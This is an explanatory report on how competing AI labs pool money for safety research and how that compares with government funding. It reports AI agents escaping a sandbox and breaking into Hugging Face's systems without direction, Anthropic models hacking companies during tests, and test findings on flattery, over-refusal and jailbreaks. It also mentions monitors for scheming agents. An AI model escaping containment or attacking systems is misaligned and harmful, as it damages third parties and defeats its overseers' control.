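# Pooled safety-research funding by competing AI labs, and how it compares with government funding

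## What it means for AI labs to pool money for safety research

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete to build the most capable AI models, and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for research on the dangers of such models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page states that the fund aims to expand the whole field of AI safety research, so work that one company helped pay for should also be useful to its rivals. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

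A pooled fund, such as the AI Safety Fund, combines money from two or more competing companies, and sometimes other donors, and gives it to research through one common process. Here the companies are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes several kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. For example, many models flatter people and agree with them when they are wrong, and alignment researchers try to train them not to. Other researchers test for dangerous abilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the AI Safety Fund to find out whether a model could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses, according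 to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Safeguards research covers barriers against misuse, such as filters that block requests for bomb recipes, and how people get round them. Security work protects the model itself, for instance from a thief who might copy it and run it with the safeguards removed.

### Four ways to pay for it

An AI company can do safety research itself, pay outsiders to do it, or split the cost with its rivals. A government can also pay for it with taxes.

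| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside one company | The company | Its own managers and researchers | The company, and others if it publishes |
| One company's grants | The company | The company, sometimes with outside advisers | Usually anyone, once the grantees publish |
| Pooled fund | Two or more rivals, often with philanthropic donors | Whoever runs the fund, under rules the donors accept | Usually anyone, once the grantees publish, though sensitive findings may go to a smaller circle |
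| Taxes | The public, through a government | A government agency or a body it sets up | Usually anyone, except where officials keep findings secret |

The last column matters because a company can spend a great deal on safety research without adding much to what its competitors know. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic, wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies like theirs do a significant share of the work on testing models for alignment, but publish it late or not at all. In their view, this leaves blind spots, because each team sees mainly its own methods.

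Real arrangements do not always fit in one row. The British government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic will each add £100 million in credits for using their models, and Google DeepMind will contribute model access and the time of its biosecurity experts. These are in-kind contributions, meaning access, computing or staff time instead of money. The credits' face value is twice the government's cash, but they probably cost the two companies less than that, and the lab cannot pay salaries with them. Although rival companies are supporting the same lab, the cash comes from taxpayers, so the lab belongs mainly in the last row.

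### Cooperation without a common budget

Rival labs also help each other with safety without a shared fund. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US competition law, listed several ways: testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, exchanging methods, sharing computing power, jointly building models for use in safety tests, setting standards, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing computing power comes closest to pooled funding, since the labs would be pooling an expensive resource. Most of the others mainly require staff time and a willingness to share information with competitors.

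The exchange of threat information is the most established of these. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement on it, after about a year in which the Forum worked out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out what members may pass on:

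- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or corrupted training data
- threats to the models, such as information about who is trying to break in and how
- worrying abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to develop biological weapons.

Only member companies receive the information. In one case, after Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies who would want to check their own models for the same weakness.

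In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also planned to try the arrangement with frontier companies outside its membership. It gave no figures for how much members had shared and named no fix that resulted. Felstead had already noted that few details of the mechanism were public. There is decent evidence that the exchange takes place, but very little on how much safer it has made anyone's models. In a later brief the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described the goal of such sharing as pooling knowledge about specific risks. This differs from a pooled fund because the companies share what they already know rather than hiring researchers to find out something new.

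Testing a rival's models goes a step further, because it produces new findings. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They sent requests through the ordinary interface that outside software uses, and each company relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could see how the model itself behaved. Both published their results on 27 August.

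Anthropic's team used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, many of them long and strange, and then scored the models' behaviour. Bowman and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 about as well behaved as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, were more likely to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as ones about spyware and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, had some trouble with flattery. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that they followed their original instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced errors but made them less useful.

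Neither company presented this as a ranking. Each knew its own models far better than the other's, and Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The exercise was more useful as an outside check on each company's models. Anthropic's researchers said they had learned about limitations in their own models. OpenAI reported that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but that some of Anthropic's tests covered situations its own tests did not. The companies ran separate tests with their own tools and had no shared budget.

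A more formal successor seems not to have gone ahead. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a proposal for a legally binding version. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the reported terms, under which each company would get access to the other's commercially available models, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the data. The proposal excluded unreleased models, where an outside warning might do the most good.

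Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai described ongoing negotiations. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a second-hand summary, but the word "neared" in The Information's own headline fits the abandoned version better.

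Ehsan also suggested why such a deal might fail. A company that lets a rival probe its model immediately exposes the model's weaknesses, while the safety benefit is spread thinly over everyone. The rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. If the company released the model despite a competitor's written warning and someone came to harm, the warning could become evidence in court. This is one commentator's reasoning, not a report of what the lawyers said. Even if it is right, it is a weaker objection to a pooled fund, because a company can pay an outside researcher to study a shared problem without showing its competitors anything.

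Rival labs also work together on standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a common method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Before this, two companies could disagree about whether the same jailbreak was urgent. The Forum is taking public comments on the method until 21 December 2026.

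Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. They want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that its main job would be to turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks, and that the founders were considering whether it should also test models in-house. The idea grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wrote that the money would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. If the body hires its own staff to develop new tests, with money from all three companies,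 it will do much of what a pooled fund does. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected that each company should answer for its own products.

A pooled fund leaves AI companies free to compete as hard as before, whereas agreements to slow development would restrict the models they build and sell. Such agreements were widely discussed after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged restraint in an essay reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

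### Public goods, spillovers and free riding

Economists have a few terms for the difficulty that all of these arrangements face. The terms are easiest to learn from an example more familiar than AI.

When an AI company releases safety research, its competitors can benefit without paying for it, which is called a spillover. Similarly, if one of six competing restaurants on a street hires an exterminator, the other five also end up with fewer rats, because rats move between buildings. Anthropic has been publishing some of its test materials, and another developer can run those tests without having paid for the years of work behind them.

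An externality is any effect of a decision on people who had no part in it and whose gain or loss the decision-maker does not have to count. A spillover is a welcome externality, but there are harmful ones too. If a restaurant owner leaves the bins open, the rats bother the whole street, including the families upstairs who have never eaten there. Similarly, when a criminal gets a badly guarded model to write spyware, the victims may never have been customers of the company that built it. The company may lose some reputation, but it does not bear most of the harm.

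A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically be kept from using. A street without rats is a public good for its restaurants. Published research is also a public good, since any lab can read about a published test and use it without using it up. The information that Forum members exchange does not run out with use either, but the members can and do keep it from everyone else. Whether safety research becomes a public good therefore depends partly on the choice to publish it. Some research, such as a repair to a fault peculiar to one model, would not help other labs even if it were published.

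A benefit that is open to all can lead to free riding. Suppose clearing the street costs $6,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of the six restaurants. No owner will pay $6,000 alone for a $2,000 benefit. If all six split the bill, each pays $1,000 and comes out $1,000 ahead, which is the argument for a pooled fund. But if one owner stays out and the other five go ahead anyway, they pay $1,200 each and the sixth gets the full $2,000 benefit for free. Each owner can see this, and if enough of them hold back in the hope that the rest will pay, the street is never cleared and all six are worse off than if they had shared the cost. Felstead quoted a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that described competition between AI developers over safety in a similar way: all would do better by cooperating, but each believes it is better off not cooperating.

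The public would also benefit from safety research that AI labs fund together, though nobody has asked it to contribute. When the labs decide how much to spend, they will naturally think of their own products and revenue. A government that funds the research through taxes can count the public's benefit along with the labs', and can collect a share from everyone, including any lab that would have stayed out of the pool.

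## The shared funds that exist and where their money goes

Competing AI companies have put money or computing power into two sizeable funds for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum manages one, the AI Safety Fund. A British government institute runs the other, the Alignment Project, which is larger and is also backed by governments and philanthropists. A similar 2026 research call from the Cooperative AI Foundation has only one frontier lab behind it.

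### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI financed the AI Safety Fund together with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The eight committed over $10 million in "initial funding", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Earlier in 2023, the companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their models, and the Forum presented the fund as part of fulfilling that commitment. The money was mainly for new tests of models' dangerous abilities and for red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

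The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit consultancy that mostly worked on subjects such as climate, food and public health, ran the fund at first, with support from an advisory committee. The committee included people from outside the industry and people with grantmaking experience, but also experts from AI companies, so the industry had input from the start.

The first grants followed in April 2024. Meridian solicited proposals from researchers who were developing ways to test models, rather than holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum announced the round in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* without naming the recipients or the amounts, though it promised a list on the fund's website that July and said that the results would be public. The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, so grantees could not use the money to look for dangers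 in a model before its release.

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the fund's support, probably from this first round, since the Forum wrote about the fund's biology grants in June 2025, six months before it announced any others.

Open calls for proposals came out in November 2024. One of them, Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), was for technical research on the risks of AI systems used in cybersecurity and on ways to make them safer. UC Santa Cruz (2024) passed this call on to its researchers, along with a parallel call on biosecurity. A third call covered tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and a fourth covered synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and recordings. The Frontier Model Forum closed applications in January 2025.

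On 12 May 2025, before any grants had been announced, the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced that it would close by the end of September because it had too little new work coming in and funding for American non-profits had become scarce. Nothing in its notice connects the closure with AI or with the fund. The Forum, which dates the news to June, then began to manage the money itself. The fund was therefore managed by an industry body whose founding members are also the fund's corporate donors.

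The grants came on 11 December 2025, about eleven months after applications closed. Meridian's collapse probably explains part of the delay. The wait was long for research on deployed models, because some of the models applicants had in mind would have had successors by then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They share more than $5 million, or about $455,000 each on average, but the Forum did not publish the individual amounts. The table groups the projects by subject, inferred from their titles and the recipients' usual work.

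| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of biological threats that involve protein mimics |
| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Biology | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
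| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparison of people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark for industrial control systems, and a study of how much AI helps people |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| Oversight of AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents |
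| Oversight of AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| Oversight of AI agents | University of Toronto | How sanctions can regulate groups of AI agents |
| Resistance to attack | FAR.AI | Measurement of the gap between models' safety and their attackers |

Seven of the 11 projects concern biology or cybersecurity, the two fields where people most fear that a criminal or hostile state could misuse a model. The FutureHouse project is the least certain of the seven because its title would also fit AI for science in general. Apollo's project comes closest to alignment. It aims to detect scheming without looking at a model's internal workings. A model "schemes" when it secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. No title mentions synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on it.

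The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security, but it has not said how much is left. If the fund started with $10 million and spent $5 million on the second round, about $5 million has to cover the first round, the running costs and whatever remains. The Forum still describes the fund as a "$10 million+" initiative, the same total as at its launch, so the donors do not seem to have added much since. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not among the donors it names.

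The Forum has also not published what each company gave, so the four companies may have paid for most of the fund or for a small part of it. Equal shares of $10 million among the eight original donors would have been $1.25 million each, or $5 million from the four companies together, but there is no particular reason to think the shares were equal. Without the actual amounts, it is hard to use the fund as evidence of how much rivals are willing to pay for shared research.

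### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models and funds research on their safety, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included public research funders from Britain and Canada, philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders joined in February 2026. Together they added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

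The companies did not all give money:

- AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
- Anthropic contributed computing resources, as it announced in a post that LatestLY reproduced. It did not give an amount.
- OpenAI gave a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which it described in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.
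- Microsoft pledged support, but the British government put no figure on it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

OpenAI's £5.6 million grant is about 21% of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million that arrived in 2026. The other £6.4 million came from Microsoft and the remaining new partners, but UK AISI has not broken down their shares. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. If it does, up to £5 million of it is computing credits rather than cash.

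Google helped to found the AI Safety Fund but does not appear among this project's backers, although Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind is on the project's advisory board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the board also includes Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who is on OpenAI's board. Other advisers include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The UK AI Security Institute asks the advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus.

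Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline, which UK AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each shortlisted team had about four weeks to improve its proposal with the help of a "research sponsor". Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the finished proposals. The sponsors did not sit on the panel, to keep the judging separate from the coaching.

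UK AISI also told applicants, in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, that each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI wrote that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the project fund more proposals that reviewers have already vetted. Both statements can be true, since a funder can choose not to score applications, but the rule would in principle let a company favour the projects it liked.

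In some ways the project works more like a shared application process than a shared fund. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, funders other than the British government may attach their own terms to a grant. Renaissance Philanthropy, also a backer, helps administer OpenAI's contribution. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI advised that projects it funds directly should last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A researcher who needs two years to work out a theory may therefore depend on the private or foreign funders.

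In February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 awards to teams in eight countries. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded (60 of 800). If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award would be £450,000, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. That is more than the AI Safety Fund's average of about £340,000, converted at the exchange rate OpenAI used.

The research is also more theoretical than the AI Safety Fund's. The 60 projects cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn). UK AISI described three of them in detail. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. A group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is studying what rules and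 incentives should apply to an AI system, and what the system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

None of these projects would give a lab a finished test to run next month, whereas SecureBio's work might. They are speculative, and could end up helping every developer at once or none at all.

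The Alignment Project has held one funding round, with a 2025 application deadline, and may not hold another. In February the British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute has since written on the project's page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It did not give a reason.

### The Cooperative AI call

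In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems can cooperate, invited proposals for a research fund of up to $10 million. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind is the only frontier lab among them, and Google.org belongs to the same company, so the fund does not pool money from competing labs.

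The call covers risks that arise when many AI agents acting for different owners deal with each other. For instance, a shopper's agent might haggle with the agents of several shops, and the market as a whole could go wrong even if each agent behaved well by itself. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the money is for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stress tests of the systems that establish an agent's identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents once they are in use.

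Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier. The full $10 million would pay for ten grants of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000. The foundation expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026. Its announcement did not give each partner's share.

Schmidt Sciences is the only donor that has supported all three of these funds. No frontier lab has done so.

### New money in late 2026

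Between September and early December 2026, competing labs do not appear to have started or enlarged any pooled fund for safety research. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic did start a pooled fund for mathematics with the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of basic science. The three committed $15 million in money and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI, to help mathematicians examine and understand results that AI produces (Exame, *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA*, 2026). The Simons Foundation will distribute the grants, partly through an open call.

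This has little to do with preventing serious harm, but it is a useful comparison. Two fierce competitors agreed on a common fund with an independent administrator, and its total is 50% larger than the AI Safety Fund's.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could become a channel for shared money. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Its tasks include supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting accidents, and accrediting independent auditors, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). Research grants are not among the reported tasks. The founders would need to fund this work, but the money would mostly go towards applying what researchers already know.

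Individual companies have been more active than the pooled funds. In November OpenAI, under pressure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the evaluators can get training data, source code and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to the engineers, depending on what they need. Apollo will study some of OpenAI's unreleased models.

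Apollo is also one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, but the fund supports only work on deployed models. The more sensitive access came from one company acting alone, perhaps because a lab is more willing to give such access to an evaluator it has chosen than to a project its rivals help fund.

OpenAI also committed $2 million in November to a research network on how AI affects children and how to protect them. The network's teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

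### How the sums compare

The pooled funds are small compared with other commitments by the same companies and their foundations. The table compares each sum with the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. Conversions from pounds use a rate of about $1.34, the rate OpenAI used for its grant.

| Commitment | Amount | Multiple of $10 million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | 1 | Safety research |
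| Cooperative AI call | Up to $10 million | 1 | Safety research |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Simons Foundation | $15 million | 1.5 | Understanding AI-produced mathematics |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 3.6 | Alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation's 2026 community grants | $50 million | 5 | Help for local non-profits |
| Anthropic's economic research | $200 million | 20 | Economic effects of AI |
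| OpenAI's cyberdefence programme | $1 billion | 100 | Subsidised tools, training and support |
| OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking commitment | $1 billion | 100 | General giving |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares (perhaps $50 billion) | 5,000 | Largely undecided |

The largest figures are not safety budgets. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund if its stockholders agree. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the shares worth nearly $50 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, saw the announcement as a plan for later rather than an action now. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might address was the effect of AI on jobs, and the money will count as safety research funding only if Anthropic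 decides to spend it that way.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has three programmes. One of them, AI Resilience, supports technical work to reduce AI's risks, so some of the foundation's $1 billion may go to safety research. Not all of it should be counted, because the foundation also makes community grants that do not fund safety work. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $50 million to 163 non-profits in 2026, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, the arts and local journalism.

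OpenAI's cyberdefence programme is closer to the subject. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* described subsidised access to the company's security tools, training and technical help for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. The programme protects people from attacks, but it pays for the use of existing tools rather than research. Even a tenth of its face value, $100 million, would be about 13 times OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project.

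Revenue would be a fairer measure than valuation, which investors' hopes can push up. The entire AI Safety Fund, including the philanthropists' part, is about $10 million. That is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, a round figure that is probably low for the leading labs. Google and Microsoft each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and $10 million is 0.005% of $200 billion. Spread over the three years since the launch, the fund comes to a little over $3 million a year from all eight donors combined.

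It would be most useful to compare the pooled funds with what the labs spend on safety research in-house, but few public figures exist. OpenAI wrote that it invests heavily in this research and that much of it depends on access to its most advanced models and a great deal of computing, which outsiders rarely have. A small pooled fund therefore does not prove that a company neglects safety.

The three research funds total about $56 million ($10 million + $36 million + $10 million), some of it from governments and philanthropists. The only company contributions with published amounts are OpenAI's $7.5 million in cash and up to £5 million in credits from AWS, roughly $14 million together. That figure excludes the companies' shares of the AI Safety Fund, Anthropic's computing, Microsoft's support for the Alignment Project and Google DeepMind's part of the Cooperative AI call. The companies' total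 contribution is certainly higher than $14 million, but it could hardly exceed $56 million by much unless the uncounted computing were very large.

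## Why a company pays for research its rivals can use

When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it paid for research that Google DeepMind and Anthropic will be able to read on the day it comes out. A company could have several reasons for doing this:

- an accident at one lab can hurt all of them
- labs save money if they share the cost of work that each would otherwise do separately
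- people trust outsiders' findings more than a company's own
- a company that pays may get more say over future standards
- visible spending on safety may make lawmakers less eager to regulate
- the company's founders and staff may care about the result.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different kinds of spending, so what the companies fund gives some clue to their reasons.

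### One company's accident can hurt its rivals

If customers and politicians cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, they may punish both after an accident. A lab that expects this has a reason to make its rivals safer, even those that have paid nothing. It should fund research that the least careful lab can use, such as methods for keeping AI agents inside a test environment, and give the results away. It should also become more generous after a scare.

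If people see a difference between the companies, one lab's accident may instead bring its rivals new customers, and the rivals then have less reason to help that lab.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no human had directed them to do so and calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

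Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said one of its models had caused the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had given much the same reason for its Alignment Project grant in February, when it wrote that safe and beneficial AI "cannot be achieved by any single organization".

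OpenAI alone bore some of the consequences. It delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

Other developers had reason to worry too, especially those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, but American officials began to bring the incident into a debate over restricting open models, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. The connection has some basis. Perrigo (2026) noted in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that open models are widely thought to be only three to six months behind closed ones, and that users can sometimes strip out their safeguards.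 More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not.

The effect on legislation is harder to judge. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists two new bills that would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. One would set up tests of advanced models before release, and the other would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. But Senator Mark Warner introduced the first bill on the same day OpenAI came forward, so work on it had almost certainly begun earlier.

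On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The attention on OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the incidents, but Anthropic was reporting its own accident, so this example doesn't show a careful company suffering for a rival's carelessness.

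Some companies gained from the incident. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Nvidia cited the episode as an argument for open models when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 36 other companies, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The alliance's members, which do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, can share models, data and defensive tools.

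One lab's accident did create trouble for others, mainly through politics. It also brought the labs closer together. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). OpenAI also published a full technical report that its rivals can learn from, after what Fortune (2026) described as significant pressure from security researchers and much of the AI industry. But the scare has not made the companies more generous toward pooled funds, as had been predicted it would. They shared tools and lessons, and OpenAI spent money on its own safeguards.

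### What happened in the chemical industry

Share prices would better measure how much one company's accident costs its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July 2026, but many chemical companies did in the 1980s, when their industry had a much worse accident.

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled the lesson that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". In 1989 the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a compulsory programme for its members with codes of conduct on pollution, plant safety and openness with neighbours. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's peer-inspection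 body similarly called each plant operator a hostage of the others.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how accidents affected the share prices of companies that were not at fault. They collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme, and followed 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices over the next five days with the prices expected without the accident. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average. The table gives the estimated loss for other companies in the same branch of the industry after an average accident.

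| Period | Loss to companies not at fault |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

For a company worth $10 billion, a loss of 1.1% is $110 million, compared with $30 million before Bhopal, which is a good reason to care about a competitor's safety. Barnett and King did not claim that such losses led the companies to create the programme. They thought fear of another very large accident had more to do with it.

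Barnett and King tested whether the losses shrank because memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no significant effect from the passage of time. They also found that an accident at a member company did less harm to other companies once Responsible Care had begun. Members had given thousands of plant tours and talked openly about risks, so investors and neighbours may have learned less that was new and alarming from an accident.

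However, Responsible Care members' shares were no better protected than non-members' when another company had an accident. Because the programme helped the industry, a chemical company could benefit without joining, and so had only a weak reason to join.

Companies can also calm investors without making anything safer. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members polluted less, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

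Larger and better-known companies, which had more reputation to lose, were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were improving, but no faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons members improved more slowly, although the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between plants and companies.

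King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. A bad performer could join and use the programme as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell the members apart. More careful emissions reporting by members may explain some of this, because it would have made them look dirtier at the start.

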